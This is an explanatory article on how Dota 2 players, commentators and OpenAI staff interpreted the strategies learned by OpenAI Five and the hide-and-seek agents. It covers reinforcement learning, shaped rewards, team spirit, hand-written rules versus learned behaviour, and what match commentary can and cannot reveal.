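# How human observers made sense of the strategies learned by OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents

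## The two games and how the agents learned to play them

OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents are computer players that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, trained in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI Five was a team of five that played the video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. The hide-and-seek agents played a far simpler game in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps, where they learned to use the boxes and ramps as tools. OpenAI trained both by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards based on the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Both also learned by self-play, practising against current or past copies of themselves instead of against people.

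Nobody at OpenAI wrote a strategy for either game, apart from some hand-written rules for a few of OpenAI Five's routine chores. Players, commentators and the researchers themselves therefore had to work out from the outside what the agents were doing and why. Their efforts are hard to follow without knowing the rules of the two games and roughly how the agents were trained.

### Dota 2

Valve Corporation released Dota 2 in 2013. Two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners, and each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Games usually last about 45 minutes.

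Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Defensive towers stand along them, and small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, walk down them in a constant stream and attack any enemy units or buildings they meet. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger, so a hero who struggles against a single creep early on can often kill several with one stroke by the end. Much of Dota 2 strategy is therefore about whether to fight now or keep gathering gold for a later fight.

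A hero who dies comes back after a wait. The player can also pay gold for a buyback, which returns the hero to the game at once but leaves less gold for items.

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Fog covers the rest, so a good player has to infer from limited evidence where the missing enemy heroes have gone.

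The two teams choose their heroes in a draft before the game. Human players had 117 to pick from at the time. OpenAI Five could play 17 of them, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the technical account of the project. OpenAI also removed a few items that let one player control several units at once. What observers learned about OpenAI Five therefore comes from its play in this reduced version of the game.

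### The network behind OpenAI Five

The Dota 2 engine runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. Each of these decisions is called a timestep and lasts about 0.133 seconds, so a 45-minute game contains roughly 20,000 of them. At each timestep the system received about 16,000 values rather than an image of the screen. These values described everything its team could legitimately see, such as the position and health of every visible unit. A human player has to click through menus and move the camera to collect the information that OpenAI Five received all at once.

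A policy is the learned function that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. OpenAI Five's policy gave each available action a probability, written π(action | everything observed so far), and the system then drew one action at random according to those probabilities. The same situation could therefore lead to different moves in different games, and a strange move that an observer saw once may just have been an unlikely draw.

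The policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them (84%) were in a recurrent component, which carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one timestep to the next. The hidden state serves as the network's memory. If an enemy hero vanished into the fog ten seconds ago, the hidden state may still hold a trace of that. It is also the obvious place to look for anything like a plan, though it consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers.

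OpenAI ran five copies of this network, one for each hero. The copies had identical parameters and nearly identical observations, plus an input that told each copy which hero it controlled. Each kept its own hidden state, or memory. When it announced the system, OpenAI (2018) noted that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. The final version did pool part of the processed observations across the five copies, so that each could respond to small differences in what the others received, but the hidden states stayed separate. No single copy directed the team, so any plan the team had was spread over the five hidden states.

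At each timestep, the network first picked a basic action, such as moving, attacking, casting a particular spell or using buyback. In the games against the world champions, it had about eight of these to choose from on average. It also picked which of up to 189 units to target and, where the action needed a location, which of 81 nearby points to aim at. Counting the combinations, Berner and colleagues found between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions on an average timestep, depending on the hero, compared with around 35 legal moves for a chess player.

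### Reward and self-play

OpenAI wanted a policy that wins, but each game produces only one win or loss, after about 20,000 timesteps, and that result gives little information about which actions mattered. OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which combined the reward for winning with smaller rewards and penalties for intermediate events that human players generally consider good or bad, such as gaining gold or losing a hero. OpenAI then subtracted the other team's reward from each team's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain from the same events.

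Learning also required some way to tell whether an action had turned out better or worse than one should have expected. The value function supplied that. It is an estimate, computed from the same hidden state as the policy, of the total reward still to come:

V = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at the coming timesteps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a hero attacks and its team collects more reward than V predicted, the training procedure, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes that attack more probable in similar situations. If the team collects less, the attack becomes less probable. The procedure also limits how far any one update can shift the policy. The policy develops over months of these updates, using batches of up to about three million timesteps.

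The discount factor γ determined how far ahead the value function looked. Berner and colleagues express this as a horizon, H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the length of a timestep. OpenAI raised the horizon during training from 60 seconds to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. With this discounting alone, a reward 14 minutes away then counted for a bit over a third as much as an immediate one. Training could therefore reinforce an action for effects that a spectator would see only much later and might not connect to the action.

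V estimates shaped reward, which differs from the chance of winning because a team can collect a lot of gold and still lose. OpenAI gave the network a separate output for predicting the winner.

The agents trained through self-play. In 80% of games the latest version of the policy played against itself, and in the other 20% it played against an older version. OpenAI included the older versions because an agent that plays only its current self may need just a narrow set of tricks to win, and can forget how to beat other opponents. The system stored a new copy every ten rounds of updates and kept a score for each. When the current agent beat an old copy, that copy's score fell and it was chosen less often, so the agent played more of these games against the old versions it still struggled to beat.

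Training began from random parameters, and OpenAI reported that in the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. By the time of its match against the world champions, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019). The agents did not learn by imitating recordings of human games, so any resemblance to human play has to come from the game itself, which may reward the same habits in any player, or from the shaped reward or the hand-written rules, both of which people wrote.

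### The matches

OpenAI Five played the following public matches. The International is the annual Dota 2 world championship, and OG was its reigning champion in April 2019.

| Date | Event | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark | Team of Dota 2 commentators | 2 wins, 1 loss |
| 22–23 August 2018 | The International | Pain Gaming; Chinese Legends | 0 wins, 2 losses |
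| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five Finals | OG | 2 wins, 0 losses |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five Arena | Members of the public | 7,215 wins, 42 losses |

The Arena wins include games that the human side abandoned. Between the public events, OpenAI arranged private matches against professional teams. On 9 August 2018, OpenAI Five won one game and lost two against Team Secret. From October to February, it won all ten games it played against Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance.

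The table covers different versions of OpenAI Five, so descriptions of its play from August 2018 and April 2019 refer to different policies. OpenAI continued a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. More than twenty times during the run, it altered the network or the game and carried over the learned parameters, a procedure it called surgery. The network had about 44 million parameters when it lost at The International. Three days after the second loss, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, which brought the count to about 157 million. The agent had completed about 10,000 years of self-play by The International and 45,000 by the Finals. In tests, the Finals version beat the version from The International in 99.9% of games, but OpenAI cautioned that the tests used the newer edition of Dota 2, which favoured the later agent.

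In May 2019 OpenAI began training a successor, named Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Rerun needed about two months and roughly a fifth of the computing power, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI built it to check whether surgery had been worthwhile, but it also gave observers a second policy, with a cleaner training history, to compare with the first.

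### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes the second project, which used the same training software and algorithm on a game with few rules. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated space with simple physics. The space contains immovable walls and rooms, which the computer generates anew for each game, along with movable boxes and two movable ramps. An agent can move around, grip an object to move it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

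A game lasts 240 timesteps. For the first 96 (40%), the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the room. No agent receives a reward during this preparation phase. At each of the remaining 144 timesteps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Apart from this, the only reward or penalty is −10 for agents that stray too far outside the play area.

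The hide-and-seek rules deliberately give agents no reward for touching a box or a ramp, which makes their habits easier to explain than those learned in Dota 2. When OpenAI Five gathered gold, the habit may have grown because gold helps to win or because the shaped reward gave credit for the gold itself, and observers can't tell which from the footage. A hider that regularly drags a box across the room gets no reward for dragging it, so if training strengthened the habit, the most likely reason is that the box later changed what the seekers could see.

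Each hide-and-seek agent acted on its own observations and its own hidden state, and it received no information about objects behind a wall or behind its back. During training, the value function also received the positions of everything the agent could not see. The value function only helps to judge how well an action turned out and plays no part in choosing actions, so the finished agents played without this extra information.

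The "autocurricula" in the paper's title are sequences of new challenges that competing agents create for one another as each side adapts. Once the hiders find a reliable way to stay out of sight, the seekers' old methods stop earning reward, and training pushes the seekers towards a method that works against the new defence. If the seekers find one, the hiders have to adapt in turn. The researchers distinguished six phases of strategy during training, although they changed neither the rules nor the reward.

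### What the reward leaves open

Greg Brockman opened the match against OG with a speech, *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, in which he told the audience that OpenAI had coded only how to learn, not how to play Dota. That is a fair description of both projects, and the difficulty for observers starts there. In an ordinary program, one can search the source code for the rule that produced a move. OpenAI's learning code contains no such rule, and the policy is a list of parameters, 159 million for OpenAI Five, none of which stands for a strategy one could look up.

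The reward is the only part of the system that people wrote to specify what they wanted. An observer can learn from it what the agents were trained to achieve, but not how they achieved it. For example, a team of hiders could collect the maximum reward of 144 in a game by hiding behind a wall that happened to be in a good place, by moving boxes during the preparation time, or because the seekers happened to search the wrong room.

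Self-play makes the score even less informative because the opponent is also improving. If hiders and seekers improve at the same rate, the hiders' average reward can stay flat for a long time, just as it would if both sides had stopped learning. OpenAI raised this problem in its post on the hide-and-seek project. Skill ratings, which compare different versions of an agent by having them play one another, solve part of the problem because they can show that today's agents beat last week's. But they cannot show whether the newer agents found a new strategy or only got quicker at the old one. Measuring what happens in the game helps more, but only if researchers choose the right measure. The total distance that boxes travel, for example, does not show where the boxes went.

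Although the researchers had built the hide-and-seek world and knew every rule in it, OpenAI reported that the agents found strategies the team had not known the environment allowed. The researchers therefore also could not list the possible strategies in advance and check which of them had appeared.

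## What players and commentators saw in OpenAI Five's play

Expert Dota 2 players were among the first people to try to infer a strategy from OpenAI Five's moves. They could see only the game itself, but they knew what a given move usually means when a person makes it, so they could quickly spot where OpenAI Five played differently from how people usually do. Their descriptions date from June 2018, when OpenAI Five was still playing amateurs, to April 2019, when it beat OG.

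### From the first tests to OG

Blitz, a Dota 2 commentator who played against an early version, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". OpenAI published the remark in June 2018 along with its own staff's observations. The heroes repeatedly gave up their safe lane, where a team can gather gold most safely, to control their opponents' safe lane. They also started attacking towers earlier than their opponents did and gave support heroes a lot of early gold, although human teams usually give supports the lowest priority for it.

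Blitz recognised the lane trade, which professionals had adopted over the previous few years. He had needed eight years of play and a tip from Team Liquid, a professional team, to learn it. He was less impressed by the heroes' last-hitting (landing the killing blow on a creep to earn its gold), which he rated at about the level of the median Dota player.

On 5 August 2018 Blitz played against a newer version at the Benchmark, in a team with Capitalist, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. All five ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four had played professionally. Purge and ODPixel commentated for a livestream audience of about 100,000, according to OpenAI (2018). Ten minutes into the first game, OpenAI Five led by 13 kills to 4. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* described how OpenAI Five's heroes grouped early to knock down towers. They did not stop to kill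 Roshan, a powerful monster that drops an item that can revive a hero.

In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the human players talked mostly about speed and boldness. Fogged said that a human team walks up to a fight and wonders whether it is stronger, whereas OpenAI Five "would just instantly start attacking". Merlini had not expected so much diving, which means chasing an enemy into the range of the enemy's own tower. "I got dove right as the first creep wave hit," he said. MoonMeander recalled that he was about to kill a wounded hero in the second game when a courier, the animal that carries items from the base, delivered a healing salve, which the hero used at once. "No way a human could have done that," he said.

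By April 2019 professional teams had seen enough of OpenAI Five to plan against it. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose unusual heroes for the first game to exploit what it saw as OpenAI Five's weaknesses in early ambushes and in dealing with randomness. The plan kept the game close at first, but OG then lost the large fights. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register (2019) that he had thought the game was won, and that OG still believed it could win the fights by splitting up the enemy heroes.

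In an interview, LiquidDota's *Jerax*, his teammate Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka said he thought OpenAI Five was strongest between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, when it moved around the map well and took towers while blocking whatever OG tried to do. He found it conservative when ahead and willing to take more risks when behind. The constant pressure made it hard for the OG players to talk to one another. He also noticed that awe had affected his judgment. When the enemy heroes attacked, he assumed "it must know something that I don't", and sometimes realised afterwards that the attack hadn't been especially clever.

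According to the writer gwern's running notes, the commentators at the OG match described much the same style as in 2018, with constant pushing, quick punishment of mistakes, and gold spent on buybacks to keep a fight going. gwern also pointed out that OG never got far enough ahead to show whether OpenAI Five still played much worse when it was losing. This limits what we can conclude from JerAx's remark about taking risks when behind. The two games lasted about 50 minutes in total, and OpenAI Five was ahead for most of the second half of that time.

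### How the style changed during training

Berner and colleagues summarise OpenAI Five's playing style in three paragraphs of their technical account. They warn that the style is "difficult to analyze rigorously" and that the shaped reward probably influenced it, and they say they are conveying the flavour of human players' comments. Although the summary isn't a measurement, it is useful because Berner and colleagues had seen many more games than any spectator.

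In their account, early versions of OpenAI Five sought large group fights instead of gathering gold for later. If OpenAI Five got ahead this way, it won quickly, often in under 20 minutes. If opponents avoided the early fights, it fell behind, had no way to recover, and lost slowly in games that often ran past 45 minutes.

Later versions still favored group fights but played more like humans. They gave more of the gold to their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They played aggressively when well ahead, and when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources. But the final version moved heroes between areas of the map much more often than human players do, and it attacked with wounded heroes when a person would have retreated. It also readily used consumable items and abilities with long cooldowns (the time before a hero can use the ability again), which people tend to save for a better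 moment.

Match reports fit the broad outline. OpenAI Five's two wins at the Benchmark took about 22 and 25 minutes. WIN.gg described its defeats at The International later that month as drawn out, and blamed them on weak ambushing and gold-gathering. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* credited it with new tricks against OG, such as jungling, or collecting gold from the neutral monsters between the lanes.

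Practice may not explain the whole change, because other things were changing at the same time. Each hero had its own courier at the Benchmark, and on 18 August 2018 OpenAI switched to one courier per team. OpenAI also raised the horizon, which gave later rewards more weight and could by itself favour gathering gold over an immediate fight. Valve updated the game as well. Rerun trained in a single version of the environment, so it would be useful for checking which changes in style recur without the changes in rules.

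The descriptions also conflict on how OpenAI Five divided its gold. Berner and colleagues report that later versions concentrated it in the strongest heroes, but JerAx came away from the OG match with nearly the opposite impression. He thought human teams were too attached to having a few "cores" who collect gold and supports who don't, and that OpenAI Five had shown the value of splitting the gold so that everyone had items before the team grouped up. Both could be right if later versions concentrated gold more than earlier ones but still less than human teams do. Neither source gives the distribution, but OpenAI published the replays of its matches, which record how much gold each hero has. Comparing the five heroes' shares with those in ordinary professional games could settle the question.

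### What live commentary leaves out

Most people who watched OpenAI Five heard a commentator explain the match as it happened. Research on human matches suggests that commentators rarely say why a player did something, even though they are experts in the game and in explaining it.

Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied commentary on StarCraft II, another fast strategy game. They took ten professional games from 2016 and 2017, covered by 16 commentators working in pairs, and kept the 1,024 remarks that explained something about the game. They sorted these remarks by the question each answered. Some answered more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

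| Question the remark answers | Remarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What did the player do, or what is the state of the game? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen, or could have happened? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play in this situation? | 233 | 23% |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% |
| Why did the player not do something else? | 6 | 0.6% |

The researchers were surprised, because about 19% of participants in an earlier study of what people want to know about automated systems had asked for a "why" explanation. To explain the difference, they suggest that viewers of professional StarCraft may know the game well enough not to need such explanations, or that commentators may not have time to give them. Explaining a decision means connecting an earlier event with something the player expects to happen later, while new events keep arriving. One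 pair of commentators was so busy with a fight that they missed a base being destroyed elsewhere on the map.

Commentators often explain a player's choices by citing a rule of play. One said that when four enemy units are across the map, a player obviously has to build more fighters, which leaves fewer workers. This explains why the player has so few workers without examining the player's thinking. It works because the player and the commentator learned the game from the same community, so a rule the commentator knows is probably one the player was following.

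OpenAI Five never studied human games, which makes the shortcut much less safe. If its heroes push a lane when the textbook recommends pushing, they can't have learned that from the textbook. The commentary sounds equally convincing whether or not the player learned from the textbook. Dodge and colleagues studied matches between humans, and commentators may ask "why" more often when the player is a machine. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), which gave people the task of understanding an AI agent in StarCraft, found that deciding where to look was a large part of the difficulty.

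### Attacking with a wounded hero

Experts sometimes proposed reasons for what OpenAI Five did, such as attacking with wounded heroes. Berner and colleagues wrote that the final version had a "very finely-tuned understanding" of when such an attack was worth the risk. WIN.gg's reporter saw the same thing against OG, in calculated fights that often left heroes alive with very little health. PC Gamer reported that the players at the Benchmark attributed this boldness to a lack of hesitation or fear.

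A human player who attacks with little health instead of retreating, wins the fight and barely survives might have been lucky once. OpenAI Five did this repeatedly, so observers inferred that it had learned to judge how much damage each side could still deal, and that it acted on that judgment without anything like nerves getting in the way.

This is probably partly true. OpenAI Five received the exact health of every visible unit at every timestep, and training strengthened the attacks that worked. But the same scenes could have several other causes.

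One possible explanation for OpenAI Five's boldness is a steady supply of healing. Every hero had its own courier at the Benchmark, so one who looked close to death might have been about to recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) connects the high-pressure style to these extra couriers, which kept bringing healing items. The extra couriers can't explain everything, because the commentators described similar pressure against OG eight months later, when each team had one courier. Still, they make the August comments about fearlessness much harder to interpret. The human players also had a courier each, but they were comparing OpenAI Five's boldness with ordinary Dota 2, where a team shared one.

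MoonMeander's story about the salve has a similar problem. Hand-written rules controlled the courier, so the policy did not time the delivery. In a Reddit Q&A in April 2019, an OpenAI team member posting as nadipity explained that heroes often used an unwanted item as soon as it arrived, especially when they had no room to carry it. If the August version did this too, the perfect timing may have been partly luck. MoonMeander had good reason to remember it because it denied him the kill, although Fogged killed the hero soon afterwards.

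Another possible explanation is the shaped reward, which gave credit for kills and took some away for deaths. If a wounded hero has a good chance of killing an enemy and a good chance of dying in the attempt, whether training encourages the attack depends partly on the sizes of the reward and the penalty. OpenAI's staff set these using their knowledge of the game, and they may have chosen well. But an attack can be a good trade under those numbers without being the best way to win, and it would look just as bold to viewers.

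Finally, people remember a wounded hero who attacks and survives more readily than one who attacks and dies, because the death looks like any other. A fair check would count the kills and deaths in every fight that a hero entered with, say, less than a quarter of its health, for both OpenAI Five and professional players. If OpenAI Five entered more of these fights and still had a better ratio of kills to deaths, that would be strong evidence of good judgment, but if it only entered more of them, "finely-tuned" would be the wrong description.

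### Moving heroes across the map

Human teams usually give each hero an area of the map and reassign heroes only occasionally, but OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more. JerAx, whose team kept getting outnumbered, felt that OpenAI Five thought a lot about "who's showing where" and how long each hero would need to get somewhere. On this reading, a hero changes lanes because the policy has some estimate of where everyone is and which side can bring more heroes to the next fight.

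Frequent movement alone is weak evidence of such a sophisticated skill, because the training set-up encouraged movement in other ways. OpenAI Five may well have had the skill, though, since the team with more heroes in a Dota 2 fight often wins, and self-play would reward a team for arriving first.

In June 2018 OpenAI described a rule that it used to make the agents try more strategies. At the start of each training game, the system assigned each hero to a random subset of the lanes and penalised it for leaving them until a randomly chosen time. Each hero therefore practised in different lanes over many games, and the policy may change lanes easily simply because it never learned to prefer one.

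Human players also have reasons to stay in their lanes that don't apply to OpenAI Five. Swapping lanes takes a conversation, which JerAx found difficult under pressure. It can also cost a player gold, and it takes them out of a role they have practised for years. The five copies of OpenAI Five's network received nearly identical observations, so they could respond to the same opening without discussing it. They had no individual stake in a lane either, because over the course of training OpenAI raised a setting it called team spirit to 1, where each hero's training used only the team's average reward. At 0, it would have used only the hero's own reward. The gap between human and machine play may therefore be better evidence of what keeps people in their lanes than of OpenAI Five's foresight.

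Team spirit also accounts for much of the selflessness that Blitz noticed. When every hero's training uses the team average, a hero loses nothing by letting a teammate take some gold. "Selfless" describes the behaviour well, but in a person it would also suggest that they had overcome a temptation. The Dota 2 commentator Sheever went further after an exhibition game in April 2019 in which some of OpenAI Five's heroes were her teammates. OpenAI reported her saying "he believed in me" about one that died while helping her. The hero might equally have misjudged the fight. She was plainly enjoying herself, and the remark needn't be taken literally, but it shows how easily a familiar action leads people to assume a human motive.

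Reporters also inferred a lot from the heroes' movement. After the OG match, Dot Esports concluded from the second game that the bots could adapt by swapping positions and strategies on the fly. But Upcomer noted that the system did not learn between games. A new draft and a different course of play would be enough to put the heroes in different places, without any change in the policy.

### OpenAI's own guesses

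OpenAI's staff could inspect every parameter, but they often had to reason from visible actions like everyone else. For example, they tried to explain OpenAI Five's use of wards, which are items a player places on the ground to reveal the surrounding area. PC Gamer's reporter noticed that OpenAI Five often put them in awkward places.

OpenAI had seen something similar when it first trained the agents to use wards. The heroes seemed to drop them in whatever direction they were walking. At the time, the network used one output to choose both where to move and where to place a ward, and the staff suspected it was mostly used for movement. They copied the output so that each task had its own, then continued training.

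In April 2019 OpenAI Five was still placing wards strangely, sometimes four in the same spot. When a Reddit user asked about it in nadipity's thread, a team member called suchenzang suggested that the heroes were getting rid of wards to make room for more valuable items, but added that with learned behaviour "we can only theorize". Another team member, FakePsyho, called it "one of those weird mysteries" and thought the warding had been better at the Benchmark.

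Unlike spectators, the staff could change the system and see what happened. If the full-inventory theory is right, giving the heroes more inventory space should make them drop fewer wards in pointless places. Without a test like that, the theory is about as well supported as JerAx's idea about travel times. Both fit what people saw, but so do other explanations.

### The few comments that numbers can check

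Berner and colleagues give no counts for their remarks about lane changes, wounded heroes or long-cooldown abilities, but a few other comments can be compared with numbers.

OpenAI reported an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds for OpenAI Five in June 2018. Berner and colleagues measured 217 milliseconds for the final system, compared with roughly 250 for a typical human reaction to something seen. After the OG match, the blogger Alex Irpan wrote that the reactions looked more believable than before, like those of a player with excellent mechanics, and guessed that OpenAI might have added a delay. The two figures fit his impression, although they don't show when the change happened. They also suggest that reaction time alone gave OpenAI Five only a small edge over OG. The players' sense that it knew things instantly may come more from its receiving all the visible information at once.

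Spectators also noticed a weakness that showed up in OpenAI's training results. In the second Benchmark game, a human player blocked the path of one of OpenAI Five's heroes with Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker that raises a wall of rock. The blocked hero stood still, and PC Gamer's reporter wondered whether it was confused. Berner and colleagues later wrote that their agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, and that Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in training games as a result. The reporter had seen an instance of a recurring problem, though it was more specific than "confused" suggests.

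### Whether professionals changed their own play

If experts learned something new about Dota 2 from watching OpenAI Five, it might show in their later games. The best claim of this kind concerns an earlier, simpler bot that OpenAI built in 2017 for one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI reported that dozens of professionals trained with it in the months after that year's International. Blitz said that the bot's fast pace had changed how people thought about one-on-one games and that everyone had adapted to keep up. He was in a position to know, but this is one commentator's impression, relayed by the company that made the bot, and one-on-one play leaves out most of the teamwork in a normal match.

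There is less evidence for the five-hero system. MoonMeander told PC Gamer that he would like his team to practise the first ten minutes of games against it if OpenAI first taught it all the heroes and items. OpenAI never did that, and it closed public access after four days in April 2019. OpenAI reported that testers who played alongside the bots said they had learned from them, but it did not specify what they had learned.

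JerAx's account is the most useful because it is specific. When LiquidDota's interviewer asked what he might add to his own game, he mentioned attention to objectives, teamwork and a less rigid view of supports. He said that "the AI has convinced me there are better ways of playing Dota". But he also said he had long believed that human teams divide their gold badly, so OpenAI Five strengthened an opinion he already held. There were also no later matches yet to show whether he made the changes he was considering.

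After losing to OpenAI Five, OG won The International again that August. In a later panel discussion about OG's two titles, rival professional Kuro "KuroKy" Salehi Takhasomi claimed that OG took its winning style from his own team, saying, "They literally stole our stuff." Dot Esports' *KuroKy reveals how N0tail and OG ‘stole’ their playstyle* reports the claim. It is no more neutral than OpenAI's claims about its bots, but it offers a human source for a style that someone might otherwise credit to OpenAI Five.

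Professionals could also learn only so much from a game with 17 heroes, and Irpan regretted that strategies learned with so few might not carry over to full Dota 2. After the OG match, he thought early buybacks might be worth more than people assumed, but he couldn't tell whether the bot had discovered something or was just playing strangely. Comparing professional matches from before and after April 2019 could help show whether anyone copied such habits. But Valve was updating the game about every two weeks, and rule changes can shift how everybody plays without any influence from an AI.

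## How much of OpenAI Five's visible play was learned

At the Benchmark, hand-written rules controlled the purchase and delivery of the healing salve that saved a hero from MoonMeander, although the save looked like quick thinking. The learned policy produced other moves that looked no more deliberate. Spectators can't tell the two apart on screen without OpenAI's account of how it built and trained the system.

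### What OpenAI scripted

Berner and colleagues list the decisions that hand-written rules still made when OpenAI Five beat OG.

| What a spectator saw | What controlled it against OG |
|---|---|
| A hero moving, attacking, casting a spell or using an item | Policy |
| A dead hero returning by buyback | Policy (rules until December 2018) |
| The items a hero bought, and in what order | Rules |
| The ability a hero improved on reaching a new level | Rules |
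| The six items a hero kept ready to use | Rules |
| The courier's trips | Rules |

Most of these rules were left over from the start of the project, when the policy controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gave the policy control of more actions over time, and saw no need to continue once the system played at a superhuman level.

The shopping rules kept each hero stocked with consumable items such as healing salves until a certain point in the game. Each hero bought larger items in a fixed order. OpenAI credits Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, with the Dota 2 guides and item orders it drew on. In nadipity's Reddit thread, the team said it also tried different scripted purchases and kept those that won more games. Brockman left out the shopping rules when he told the audience that OpenAI hadn't coded how to play Dota.

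A single visible act often depended on both the rules and the policy. The rules handled buying the wards that puzzled spectators, and the policy chose where to place them. JerAx admired how OpenAI Five spread its gold so that every hero had items. The policy influenced which heroes collected that gold, and the rules spent it on items.

The quality of play also doesn't show which actions followed hand-written rules. In an OpenAI experiment, the policy learned to choose which items to keep ready and did so about as well as the rules. Shortly before the OG match, training became unstable, and the team undid many recent changes, including this one. A spectator would have had little chance of telling which version was playing.

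The 2017 one-on-one bot's play was also partly learned and partly shaped by staff. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* recounts how a professional called Pajkatt beat the bot by buying an early magic wand, an unusual choice. OpenAI then added his item order to the list that the bot used in training. Anyone who saw a later version handle that order well might have concluded that the bot had learned from its defeat on its own.

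### What the reward encouraged

The policy's own choices also owe something to people, because OpenAI's staff decided which events to reward. These are some of the entries in the shaped reward:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, the revival item that Roshan drops | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
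| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

The staff gave kills a negative reward to offset part of the large reward that a kill already earns through gold and experience.

OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes since the game began. Heroes earn far more gold late in a game, so without this factor training would have concentrated on the late game. The factor also made the reward for destroying an outermost tower 1.35 after 10 minutes but only 0.81 after 20. It therefore encouraged early attacks on towers, apart from any effect they had on the chance of winning.

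This weakens an argument that OpenAI made in June 2018. OpenAI Five's heroes were giving up gold to group together and attack towers, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the system sacrificed short-term rewards for long-term ones such as control of the map. But destroying a tower also earned a reward, and two-thirds of it arrived gradually as the tower lost health. With the final settings, destroying an outermost tower gave each hero as much reward as a teammate gaining 1,875 gold. The heroes may have been giving up one quick reward for a larger one that was also quick.

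That comparison depends on team spirit, the setting that shares reward among teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the five heroes earn ρ̄ on average, training uses

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero gains 100 gold, worth 0.6, while its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0 it keeps the full 0.6. At τ = 0.3, where OpenAI Five started, it gets 0.456 and each teammate gets 0.036. At τ = 1, where OpenAI Five ended, all five get 0.12. The total is always 0.6.

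OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the team, but it started with a low team spirit (τ) because sharing rewards makes it harder to learn which actions helped. At τ = 1, a hero that has just made a good attack may get a lower reward because a teammate died elsewhere. In small tests, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the start, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it.

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of the system on wins and losses alone. It learned more slowly, but it reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written bot about 100. After watching its games, they judged that it played the opening worse than agents trained with the shaped reward but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. So coordinated fighting can develop without rewards for gold or towers, while OpenAI Five's strong openings probably depended more on the shaped reward.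 However, this was a single small run that stopped far below the skill of the version that beat OG.

### What training varied

OpenAI randomised many conditions in the training games, including which heroes played, their starting gold and strength, and their items. The random items came from records of what people usually buy for each hero. These records were the project's only use of data from human games.

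Roshan is an example of why this mattered. Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill him and learned to stay away, and they would have kept avoiding him even after they became strong enough. OpenAI therefore set his health in each training game to a random value between zero and full, so that he was sometimes easy to kill. An observer who saw only the reward table would have expected constant attacks on him, since the Aegis he drops earns as much reward as a win.

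The lane rule addressed another bad habit, in which all five heroes at one stage kept moving down a single lane together. This brought quick rewards but left the gold in the other lanes. The rule subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent outside its assigned lanes, so seven seconds reduced the reward about as much as dying. In a later small-scale test, agents learned almost as well without the rule. The test measured skill, not movement, so the rule may still have contributed to the lane changes that JerAx noticed.

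### Buyback

Hand-written rules decided when OpenAI Five's heroes bought back at the Benchmark, at The International and against Team Lithium in October 2018. OpenAI gave the policy this choice during training, on 14 December, and buyback decisions were learned behavior in the OG match the following April.

When OpenAI switched all at once from rules to learned control of buyback, the policy used buyback worse than the rules had. Because both teams in self-play were misusing it, the rest of the strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks. OpenAI instead introduced learned control gradually, from 0% to 100% of training games, and slowed the increase if the agent's skill dropped.

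Even then, the policy didn't fully control buybacks, because a hero needs enough gold to buy back and hand-written rules did most of the spending. Berner and colleagues thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", which suggests that the rules saved some gold for this purpose. If so, the policy learned when to buy back, but people programmed the saving.

OpenAI Five bought heroes back early in the first game against OG, which struck observers as odd. Brockman said the choice was unsurprising because the system generally favours tactics that bring short-term gains (Player.One, 2019).

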